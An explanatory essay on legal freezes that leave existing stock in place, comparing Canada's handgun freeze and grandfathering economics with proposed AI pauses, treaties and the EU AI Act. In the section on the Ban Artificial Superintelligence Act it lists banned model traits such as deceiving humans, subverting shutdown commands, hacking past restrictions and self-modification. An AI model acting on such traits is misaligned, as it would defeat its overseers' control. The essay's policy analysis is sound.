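# Freezes on dangerous AI that leave existing models, access and chips in place

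## How a freeze works and what happens to the existing stock

A freeze is a rule that stops new production, sale, training or access from a set date without removing everything that already exists. Governments have used such rules for firearms, power plants, refrigerants and network equipment. A law against dangerous AI could similarly require companies to stop training or releasing new models while letting people keep using the models, downloaded files and computer chips they already have. How much the law achieves would depend on how long those models, files and chips last and what people can do with them in the meantime.

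Canada applies a freeze to handguns and a stricter ban to many assault-style firearms. On 21 October 2022 it stopped individuals from buying, selling or transferring handguns, with a few exceptions. People who already owned one kept it, and licensed owners may still use their registered handguns for target shooting and collecting, according to Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2025). According to *Gun Control*, Éducaloi's legal guide for the Quebec public, the federal government has banned more than 2,500 makes and models of assault-style firearms, mostly rifles, since May 2020, and their owners must surrender, deactivate or export them.

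The handgun rule is an example of grandfathering, which lets people keep or use what they lawfully had before a rule began. The rifle rule is a possession ban, which forbids keeping an item even if the owner acquired it lawfully. Canada softened the ban with a buyback, which pays holders to surrender, disable or replace restricted items, and an amnesty, which protects holders from prosecution while they dispose of them. The amnesty was due to end on 30 October 2026. After the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, the government extended the amnesty until 90 days after the court's decision, which the government expects in 2027 (Public Safety Canada, *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes*, 2026). Until the amnesty ends, any rifle not yet given up stays with its owner, as it would under a freeze.

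### The stock equation

The frozen stock is the set of items or access rights that a freeze lets continue. It shrinks by attrition, meaning wear, loss, death, disuse or voluntary disposal. It can also grow through leakage, meaning additions that evade the rule or fall under an exemption. Canada's handgun freeze permits some leakage, since people with an authorisation to carry and competitors in Olympic and Paralympic shooting disciplines can still acquire suitable handguns. Public Safety Canada reports that in April 2024 two gun-control groups, PolySeSouvient and Danforth Families for Safer Communities, asked the minister to cap the number of handguns each exempt shooter may own and to require shooters to surrender them on retiring from the sport. The cap would reduce additions to the stock, and the surrender rule would later remove some of the exempt handguns.

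One line of arithmetic ties these flows together:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − rate of loss) − buybacks − seizures + leakage

If a stock of 1,000 items shrinks by 2 per cent a year, with no buybacks, seizures or leakage, 980 items remain after one year and about 817 after ten. The half-life, the time it takes for half the stock to disappear at a constant rate of loss, is ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.98), or about 34 years. At a loss of 5 per cent a year it would be 13.5 years, and at 20 per cent about three. The rate of loss therefore determines whether a freeze halves the stock within one government's term or over a generation.

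If a stock of 1,000 items loses 2 per cent a year and 20 new items leak in each year, the stock never falls, because leakage replaces the 20 items lost to attrition. If 10 leak in each year, the stock falls only towards 500, where a 2 per cent loss is 10 items. In general, a stock with steady leakage settles at the yearly leakage divided by the yearly rate of loss, however long the freeze lasts.

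A buyback reduces the stock at once. Removing 200 of the 1,000 items in a single year achieves what would take attrition alone eleven years. But if 20 items a year still leak in, the stock slowly climbs back towards 1,000, because attrition now removes only 16 of the remaining 800 each year.

The constant loss rate is a simplification. Old items usually fail faster than new ones, and a freeze can slow the losses because owners have more reason to repair items they cannot lawfully replace. The starting stock can also grow, because people who see a freeze coming can buy before the cut-off date and keep what they bought. Canada brought in its handgun freeze by regulation while the bill was still before Parliament. The government did this to minimise new acquisitions immediately, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Firearms Act* (2022).

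### Why lawmakers leave existing items alone

Changing what already exists often costs more than it is worth. In *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, the Harvard legal economist Shavell (2008) gives the example of a house 30 feet from the road when a new zoning rule requires 50. Moving it would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for a mostly aesthetic benefit, and zoning law lets such houses stay. But towns do make existing properties meet new rules on safety fencing and dangerous signs, where compliance is cheap and lives may depend on it.

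Lawmakers also appeal to fairness towards people who planned around the old rule. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), the US Supreme Court wrote that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted". Louis Kaplow, also of Harvard Law School, argues in *Transition Policy* (2003) that this reasoning is circular. He says people expect protection only where it is customary, so their expectations cannot show which custom is right.

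A government that physically takes property may owe the owner its value, though Kaplow notes that a regulation with much the same effect may create no such right. Grandfathering existing holdings avoids most of the dispute over whether compensation is owed. It also means officials don't have to value each holder's loss, although they still have to establish who held what before the cut-off date.

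An exemption can also quiet opposition from people who stand to lose a great deal, who organise more readily than a public whose members each gain a little. Kaplow mentions taxi owners and broadcasters who paid heavily for scarce licences and would fight deregulation less hard if they were compensated. He distrusts this bargain because it can buy off opposition to bad reforms as easily as to good ones, the politically influential losers are the most likely to be compensated, and a reputation for protecting privileges encourages people to lobby for them.

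### Shavell's case for grandfathering

Shavell turns the point about cost into a model with two periods. In the first, a firm spends x₁ on a durable safety device, before anyone knows how much harm h an accident would do. By the second, h is known. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as spending on precaution x rises. For a firm starting afresh in the second period, the best spending is x\*(h), the amount that makes the cost of precaution plus expected harm as small as possible. The older firm has already paid for a device that still works, so it should keep the device as long as

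p(x₁)h ≤ x\*(h) + p(x\*(h))h

The left side is the expected harm with the old device. The right side is the cost of the new precaution plus the expected harm that remains after installing it. Rearranging gives x\*(h) ≥ [p(x₁) − p(x\*(h))]h, which means the firm should be left alone if the new precaution costs at least as much as the extra expected harm it would prevent.

In Shavell's numerical example, a firm's old device holds the risk of an accident at 7 per cent. If the harm from an accident turns out to be $700,000 and a new $20,000 device would cut the risk to 5 per cent, the firm should keep the old device. Its expected harm is $49,000, while switching would cost $55,000 ($20,000 for the device plus $35,000 in expected harm). If the harm is $900,000 and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4 per cent, the firm should lose its exemption, because keeping the old device would cost $63,000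 and switching would cost $58,000. A newcomer should buy the new device in both cases, because it has no old one to keep.

Practical costs shift the balance. With upkeep m for the old device, scrap value s and a transition cost t for making the change, the condition becomes

p(x₁)h + m ≤ x\*(h) + p(x\*(h))h − s + t

In the $700,000 case, either upkeep of $9,000 or a scrap value of $10,000 is enough to overturn the exemption. In the $900,000 case, a transition cost of $8,000 restores it.

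Shavell's model fits a smoke scrubber better than it fits a weapon or a dangerous AI model. An existing scrubber already prevents some harm, so a better one adds little. Shavell separately considers people who took no earlier precaution, which would include someone who holds a hazardous item with no safeguard. For them, changing brings the full benefit of the precaution, and only the transition cost can justify an exemption. For most of the freezes discussed here, the argument therefore depends on how the cost to holders of giving up the item compares with the full harm it can do.

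The case for an exemption can also change with time. The Clean Air Act exempted US power plants built before 1970 from its stricter standards, with no end date. Old plants need more upkeep as they age, and pollution controls improve, so Shavell would limit how long the exemption lasts or make owners produce evidence for continuing it. The case for exempting the house too near the road doesn't weaken in this way, because moving it remains expensive and of little benefit.

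He identifies two ways holders game an exemption. A firm that would have entered the business later may enter early to qualify, which adds to the harmful activity and makes grandfathering desirable less often than the basic model suggests. And if holders lose the exemption by spending more than a set amount on alterations, some will keep their spending just under the limit, even when a bigger renovation would be worthwhile and would make compliance cheap.

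### Kaplow's case against relief

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that the risk of a change in the law resembles other business risks, which governments normally leave to the market. He concluded that government relief from such changes is generally less efficient than leaving this risk to the market too.

His later paper explains the mechanism with floods. If people expect the state to pay for flood damage, they build too much on the flood plain, because they keep the profits from dry years but don't bear the flood losses. Producers behave the same way when a product may turn out to be harmful. If they know that a ban would fully apply to them, they invest less the more likely the harm is, but if they expect an exemption, they invest as if part of the danger did not exist.

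Private insurance does not undo this, because people insure the loss the state leaves to them, and their premiums don't reflect the state's share. Kaplow showed formally that government relief remains inefficient even when insurance itself makes people less careful.

When a product is harmful, Kaplow ranks grandfathering below compensation as a form of relief. Both weaken producers' incentive to look ahead, but a government can compensate producers and still stop production, while grandfathering lets existing producers continue. They may even end up richer than before, since the ban shuts out new competitors. The same logic would apply to the owner of a data centre full of chips that rivals can no longer buy.

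Shavell replies that this argument suits taxes and strict liability, under which a party pays for whatever harm it causes and so weighs its old investments correctly without help. But under regulation by standards, he says, a competent regulator exempts only those for whom change would be wasteful, and the exemption cannot distort the earlier investment because a standard already dictated it. That last point holds only if there was an earlier standard. Where a product was largely unregulated before the cut-off date, its makers chose freely how much to build and how risky to make it, so Kaplow's objection mostly applies.

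Shavell and Kaplow also differ over insurance. In *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014), Shavell starts from the premise that insurance against legal change is largely unavailable, mainly because a new law affects many policyholders at once. He concludes that governments should generally soften legal change. Kaplow argues that large companies' shareholders already spread the risk across many investments. Together, these positions favour relief for an individual with one costly item over relief for a widely held corporation, though political influence does not usually distribute relief that way.

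Kaplow's result depends on the government banning the right things, which he assumes for most of his analysis. If the government bans a useful product by mistake, the fear of an uncompensated ban will have discouraged something worth making.

### Three AI stocks

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware. Developers produce the weights through training, in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers until the model performs well on its data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A finished model needs no further training to run, so a law that caps training compute can block the next model and still leave every finished one as usable as before. A freeze could leave three kinds of stock in place: existing models,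 access and chips.

Hosted access means using a model through a website, an app or a programming interface while it runs on the provider's computers. Customers have an account or a contract but not the weights, so they cannot copy the model. They can, however, collect its outputs and train another model on them, a technique called distillation. Access does not wear out, but the provider can switch it off, so how quickly it is lost depends on the provider or the law. Most of the burden of the transition falls on customers who have built their work around the model.

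Downloaded weights come from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The holders may be companies, universities or private individuals, and no register lists them all. Making an exact copy takes almost no effort. Holders can replace ageing files with fresh copies, so attrition comes mostly from people deleting models they no longer use. Leakage can grow with the stock. If holders delete 2 per cent of copies a year and make 3 per cent new ones, the stock increases under a freeze. Even a steep fall in the number of copies may not last, because a single remaining copy is enough to replace the rest.

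Installed chips are the specialised processors that train and run models. Cloud companies and AI developers hold most of the powerful ones, usually in data centres, and governments, universities and individuals hold others. Copying a chip requires an advanced factory, so leakage means smuggling, exempt sales or illicit production. Chips also fail and become obsolete, which makes them the closest of the three to the 1,000 items in the equation. But they provide new training compute for as long as they run. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed, deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and can deliver nearly the same again in the next 100.

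## What AI laws and proposals would leave in place

Six recent texts would restrict AI while leaving some existing models, access or chips in place. Two are bills in the US Congress. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development, and the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act would stop data centre construction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that opposes building superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. The European Union's AI Act is already law. China proposed new export controls in October 2026, and the AI company Anthropic announced its own pause the following month.

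| Text | What it stops | What may continue | Cut-off date | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training or changing systems of 10²⁵ operations or more; deploying unreleased ones; possessing any system with a "precursor" trait | Use of released systems that have no such trait | When the bill becomes law | An order from a new federal AI department |
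| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Use of existing models; smaller training runs, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP | When the treaty takes effect | Extra controls if an existing model is dangerous to use |
| Data Center Moratorium Act | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Existing data centres and all models | When the bill becomes law | Nothing in the moratorium; a later safety law might |
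| EU AI Act, Article 111 | Supplying high-risk systems that miss the new requirements | Older high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | A significant change in design; for public authorities, 2 August 2030 |
| China's draft export controls | Exporting 23 AI technologies without a licence | Exports of technology already public; foreign use through websites and apps | When the final list takes effect | Depends on whether the technology is public |
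| Anthropic's pause | General release of new frontier models | Models already released | 30 November 2026 | Nothing in the pause |

### The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced this bill as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on less powerful "advanced" systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued safety rules.

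According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, an advanced system is generally one trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that threshold in about 29 days. The department's secretary would adjust the threshold each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task.

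The limit on deployment covers only unreleased systems, so companies could apparently keep running models they had already released. Customers would keep their hosted access, and people who had downloaded weights could still use them. But the models could not improve, and the pause, read literally, would also prevent a company from retraining a released model to fix a security flaw, or a hospital from fine-tuning a downloaded one on its own records. A company might still be able to add a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, depending on whether "system" means the weights alone or the whole product.

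The pause has no fixed end date. A president who disliked the law could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, which would keep new models off the market while old ones stayed on sale. Once the department was running, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order the owner of a model already in service to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, as Amanda Caswell explains in *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

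### The clause on possession

Another part of the bill would ban systems based on their abilities, regardless of how much computing was used to train them. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, as Del Schlangen reported in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The list also includes bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and a company's internal use would count as deployment.

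The pause resembles Canada's handgun freeze, while this clause resembles its ban on assault-style rifles. The clause would apply to a company that stores a model's weights and to an individual who has downloaded a copy. Customers with hosted access would lose the service once the provider had to give up the model. Canada pays owners for the rifles they surrender. Caswell reports that violators of the US bill could forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the offence.

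The two clauses can operate together because the pause leaves released systems out of its own prohibitions without giving anyone a right to keep them. A large released model could stay in service if it had none of the listed traits, but would be illegal if it had one, regardless of when its maker released it. A small model could fall outside the pause and still be illegal to possess, for example if its developer had used distillation to give it a stronger model's hacking skills.

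A conflict arises when a company tries to make a released model lawful by removing a forbidden trait. The department's duties would include supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Removing a capability usually takes further training, which the pause forbids for large systems. The department would also still be hiring the people meant to supervise the work. Without a specific exception, the company could not keep the model as it was or repair it, so its safest course would be to delete it. Congress could allow changes that only remove capabilities, though someone would have to test that the changes did nothing else.

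### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

Schlangen argues that it would, citing mainly the sponsors' own press release, which describes current AI models as able to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits.

Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI use in research and development. Schlangen accepts that people could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that a system that automates research meets the definition however "greatly" is interpreted.

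The criminal penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison, cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A company whose own tests had found a listed trait would therefore have trouble arguing that it kept the model innocently.

Caswell reads the bill more mildly, writing that it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot because its restrictions concern superintelligence, dangerous capabilities and advanced systems that meet certain technical requirements. She expects the bill to matter more for the next generation of models. Her reading is plausible for a weak chatbot, but it offers little reassurance to the makers of the strongest models, which have the abilities Schlangen has in mind. Even a weak chatbot can write a convincing lie, so its legal position would depend on how narrowly the department or a court defined the capacity to deceive humans.

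The sponsors' statements support both readings. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. At a Politico conference in September, he called for a pause only on the most advanced systems, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. But in a statement from Sanders's Senate office, Casar described current models as "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and urged Congress to immediately ban systems too powerful to control. According to the later press release, the bill would "immediately halt" certain dangerous capabilities. If existing models have those capabilities, the government probably could not halt them without changing or withdrawing the models.

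A defender of the narrower reading could argue that automating the "process" of AI research means doing all of it without people. Casar's account in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* fits this reading. He describes the bill's target as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The word "automate" would then not cover models that still depend on researchers' direction, but "greatly accelerate" might. Schlangen also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

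American courts sometimes resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. That might help an executive at trial, but few companies would rely on it to keep a service running. Schlangen has the better argument about the strongest current models. Congress could settle the question by exempting systems released before a stated date, or by saying that it intends to withdraw them.

### The sponsors' case

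In an interview in WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar compares superintelligent AI to a superweapon that people could not control or switch off. Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The sponsors liken the bill's prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If the danger is that great, a model's release date is a poor reason to exempt it. Towns likewise make old houses meet new safety rules when lives may depend on them. On this view, the reach of the possession clause is a strength of the bill.

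The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The September press release instead refers to AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. The change makes existing models less likely to count as superintelligence, so the list of precursor traits is the greater threat to models already in use.

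Critics object that a pause would help China overtake the United States. Casar replies that Chinese models currently train on American ones, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese companies too. This argument works for future American models, but if today's hosted models stay in service, Chinese developers can keep using their outputs for distillation. Withdrawing those models would cut off more of this training material, but it would hurt American customers much more than a pause on new models would.

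Casar cites a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive think tank, in which about 70 per cent of Americans supported an immediate ban on superintelligence and about 25 per cent opposed one. Some employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

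Both versions remain in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, though members could reintroduce them. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, which he thought might attract some Republicans. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill, so the dispute over that bill's definitions may well extend to the new one.

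### The draft treaty

MIRI's proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP across many countries. That limit is a tenth of the US bill's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could go ahead under monitoring. The same 10,000 chips would reach 10²² FLOP in about 42 minutes and 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three days. Governments would also locate and track chips so that each could check what the others were training.

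Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, people could keep using existing models, including those trained beyond the new limit. They want to stop progress towards superintelligence while preserving the benefits of current AI, so their main restrictions apply to making models more capable.

This approach assumes that the models in use on the cut-off date are safe enough to keep. MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, warns that a model already dangerous in use would need controls on its use as well. Whether the exemption is safe therefore depends heavily on when a treaty takes effect. A two-year delay after the draft's publication would exempt two more years of models. If METR's estimate of faster progress holds, each year of negotiation would also add a bigger jump in ability to the exempted models than the year before.

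The limits would also weaken as developers learned to train more capable models with the same amount of computation. A threshold that stops a dangerous training run today may permit an equally dangerous one later, unless the parties lower it.

### The data centre moratorium

Sanders's other bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, S. 4214, 2026), would stop the construction of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. It would not freeze training runs. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Sanders introduced the bill in March 2026 and announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat.

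Under the proposed moratorium, existing data centres could keep running with all their chips, and companies could keep using them to serve existing models or train new ones. This fits poorly with the bill's stated reasons. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, quotes an open letter that asked laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a later call by AI pioneers including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The moratorium would limit how much computing capacity companies could add in the United States, without directly imposing either the pause or the prohibition. Developers would have to divide the capacity they already had between customers and new training runs.

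Even that limited effect depends on the ban on upgrades, because owners could otherwise multiply their computing power by putting newer chips in their existing buildings. But an upgrade is hard to define, because chips fail and manufacturers stop making old models. Letting owners replace a broken chip with the nearest one on sale would gradually upgrade the data centre, while allowing only identical parts would reduce its capacity as spares run out.

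Like the pause in the superintelligence bill, the moratorium depends on a later political act. Congress would have to agree on a safety law to end it, so opponents of data centres would have a reason to block even a good law. Companies that already owned data centres might not push for one quickly either, since the freeze would protect them from new competitors, as Kaplow's account of grandfathering predicts.

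### Older systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or control medical devices. Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on sale before the cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

That date was originally 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed both the high-risk requirements and the cut-off. The cut-off is now 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives companies more time to prepare for the requirements, but also to release systems that will qualify for the exemption.

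The exemption can cover new copies of an existing design as well as copies already supplied. When the European Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, it explained that a provider which had lawfully supplied one unit before the cut-off could keep supplying others of the same type and model, as long as the design stayed the same. A software company could therefore keep signing up customers for an old recruitment system for years, which would increase the number of users in the stock equation even though the design was frozen.

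The Act's introductory recitals treat a "significant change" as the same thing as a "substantial modification" in the main text. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the rules) and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Turning a tool that sorts customer emails into one that ranks job applicants would clearly count, while fixing a display error would not. Updates to the underlying model are harder to classify. An older system may never have gone through the Act's assessment, so there may be no record of which updates its provider had planned, and the provider has a reason to describe each update as minor.

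Some of the EU AI Act's exemptions for existing systems expire even if the systems are not changed. Providers and users of existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers that put a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements for such models. The Act's outright bans, which cover practices such as certain kinds of social scoring, have applied to both old and new systems since February 2025.

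### China's draft export controls

China's proposal would restrict AI exports but not training or use at home. On 16 October 2026, the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

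The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or published papers. China has little choice, since it has no practical way to recall weights that people abroad have downloaded. China also plans simplified licensing for open-source exports, which would let developers keep releasing technology publicly with the government's approval. Exporters already have to register the listed technologies in advance, and must do so until a final list takes effect, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

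The Chinese government gives up little control by exempting hosted access, because Chinese providers can still suspend foreign customers' accounts. The United States, by contrast, has restricted access to computing. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

### Anthropic's voluntary pause

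Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's measures on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic has stopped the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it improves the filters that block misuse. It has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January 2027. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

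Customers keep the models they already have, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released earlier that month. The pause on releases only deprives them of the next improvement. Anthropic can also keep developing models that the public cannot use. Amodei's condition for lifting the pause is more specific than those in the two US bills, but the company decides for itself whether the filters are good enough.

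In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, gave a median estimate that delaying the start of Anthropic's training by at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its pause does not bind its competitors.

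## Firearms already owned: buying before the cut-off and slow decline after it

Canada requires owners to register every handgun, so officials can track each year how many remain under its freeze. At the end of 2025, three years after the freeze began, the register still listed more firearms in the class that includes most handguns than at the end of 2021. The freeze ended years of rapid growth, but since 2023 the stock has shrunk by less than 2 per cent a year. Two older American freezes let owners resell the firearms they had, so those stocks do not shrink in the main way that Canada's does.

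### Who can still acquire a handgun

Before the government introduced the freeze, about 276,000 Canadians owned 1.1 million handguns, an average of four each, according to the Canada Gazette. The number of registered handguns had risen by 74 per cent between 2010 and 2020. The freeze was less strict than the complete ban some participants wanted in consultations in 2018 and 2019, but stricter than others wanted, as they opposed any new limits.

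The freeze works by controlling transfers. An individual can lawfully receive a handgun only if the chief firearms officer for the province or territory authorises the transfer. Since 21 October 2022, officers may authorise transfers only to the exempt carriers and sport shooters. The shooters, and coaches in the same disciplines, must provide a letter from their governing body that names the discipline and confirms that they need that handgun for it.

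About 6,000 people hold an authorisation to carry a handgun, nearly all of them for work, and about 8,000 athletes qualify through their sport. Together they equal about 5 per cent of the pre-freeze number of owners, but their purchases could still eventually stop the stock from shrinking. If each of the 14,000 bought one newly imported handgun every five years, 2,800 would enter the stock each year. If the stock also lost 1.7 per cent a year, close to the recent rate, it would eventually settle at about 165,000.

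Businesses can still import handguns and sell them to the police, security companies, film producers and exempt individuals. Canadian manufacturers can still make them for export.

Most owners can no longer sell a handgun to a friend or leave it to their children. According to *Transfer of firearms from estates*, by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, which runs the register, an executor may hold a dead owner's guns while settling the estate, even without a firearms licence, unless a court has prohibited it. The executor must then transfer any handgun to an exempt person, a licensed business or a museum; export it; have a gunsmith permanently deactivate it; or call the police to dispose of it.

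This rule limits how long the exemption can last. A well-kept handgun can outlast several owners, so if families could inherit handguns, the stock might take a century or more to wear out. The limit is still distant, though, because someone who bought a handgun at age 20 in 2022 could lawfully own it in 2080.

For its first fourteen months, the freeze was based on regulations that a later cabinet could have repealed without a vote in Parliament. The RCMP's *Commissioner of Firearms 2023 Report* (2024) records that Bill C-21 wrote the freeze into the Firearms Act when the bill received royal assent on 15 December 2023. Parliament would now have to pass a new Act to lift it.

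### The rush to buy

The government introduced Bill C-21 on 30 May 2022 and put the draft regulations before Parliament the same day. The regulations could not take effect for at least 30 sitting days, so buyers had nearly five months' notice of the freeze.

Many Canadians tried to buy handguns before the cut-off. Officials received 246,058 requests to transfer handgun registrations between 23 May and 27 September, according to the Canada Gazette. Individuals normally acquired about 48,000 new and second-hand handguns a year. The requests arrived at about fifteen times that pace, although the comparison is rough because they also included transfers to businesses and museums. The firearms programme could not process them within its usual times.

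Most of the requests concerned guns already in Canada. Requests to register newly imported or made handguns rose only modestly, and shops' stocks fell sharply. The register counts guns in shops as well as in homes, so a sale from one to the other leaves the total unchanged. But under the freeze, a handgun still in a shop on 21 October could go only to an exempt buyer, another business or a customer abroad, while one sold the day before could stay with its new owner for life.

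The government partly closed the gap on 19 August by requiring an import permit for each shipment of handguns and refusing most applications. PolySeSouvient, a gun-control group, praised this as a creative way to slow the market's growth, according to CKPGToday's *Canada’s interim import ban on handguns takes effect today*. Raquel Dancho, the Conservatives' public safety critic, objected that it was aimed at law-abiding citizens and businesses instead of smugglers. The import limits kept shops from replacing the handguns they sold, but shops could still sell all their existing stock.

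Officials also applied the old rules to any request submitted before 21 October, even if they processed it months later. This was fairer to buyers whose applications were stuck in the backlog, but it also let people get a gun by applying at the last minute.

Canada could not have stopped sales to individuals on the day it announced the freeze, because the law required ministers to put the regulations before Parliament first. The next best step would have been to stop imports that day, which would have capped the number of guns people could buy before sales stopped. A freeze on AI chips announced months ahead would give buyers a similar chance to stockpile.

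### The count since 2018

Canadian law divides firearms into non-restricted, restricted and prohibited classes. Most handguns are restricted, and they make up most of that class. The figures below come from the RCMP's *2022 Commissioner of Firearms Report* and *2025 Commissioner of Firearms Report* (2026).

| End of year | Registered restricted firearms | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 983,792 | – |
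| 2019 | 1,057,418 | +7.5% |
| 2020 | 990,563 | −6.3% |
| 2021 | 1,045,608 | +5.6% |
| 2022 | 1,119,857 | +7.1% |
| 2023 | 1,126,751 | +0.6% |
| 2024 | 1,105,102 | −1.9% |
| 2025 | 1,088,514 | −1.5% |

The stock grew by about 74,000 in 2022, the year of the freeze. That was more than in 2021 but almost the same as in 2019, when there was no cut-off date to beat. The rush is much clearer in the transfer requests than in the total, as one would expect if most of the guns came from Canadian shops.

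The count peaked at the end of 2023 and then fell by 3.4 per cent in two years, or about 1.7 per cent a year. At that rate, the number of firearms on the register would take about 40 years to halve, reaching half its peak in the early 2060s. It would not fall even to its 2021 level until about the spring of 2028. Two years of data are too few to estimate the rate confidently. The number would take 36 years to halve at the 2024 rate of decline and 46 years at the 2025 rate.

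The decline will probably speed up. Few people can become new owners, so owners will grow older as a group and a larger share of them will die each year. A projection that assumes a constant rate of loss would then overstate how many guns remain in later decades, though it may be fairly accurate for the next ten years.

Licence renewals suggest that the stock shrinks mainly because owners die, emigrate or give up the hobby, and hardly at all because guns wear out. According to the RCMP, 58,464 owners of restricted or prohibited firearms had licences that expired in 2025, and 54,227 renewed them. If the other 4,237 had four guns each, the average for handgun owners before the freeze, they would account for about 17,000, which is close to the year's fall of 16,588. This is a rough check, and the match is partly luck, because some of these owners may renew late and others may have disposed of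 their guns earlier.

Meanwhile, the number of people licensed to own restricted firearms has grown from 716,348 at the end of 2022 to 794,768 at the end of 2025. Most of the new licence holders cannot buy a handgun. If a later Parliament lifted the freeze, they could start buying at once, and one year of growth like that of 2022 would add nearly twice as many handguns as the handgun count has lost since its peak.

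### What the count leaves out

The restricted class includes some rifles as well as handguns. It excludes most handguns with short barrels or in .25 or .32 calibre, which the law classes as prohibited and the register lists separately. The published totals do not separate handguns from other guns in either class.

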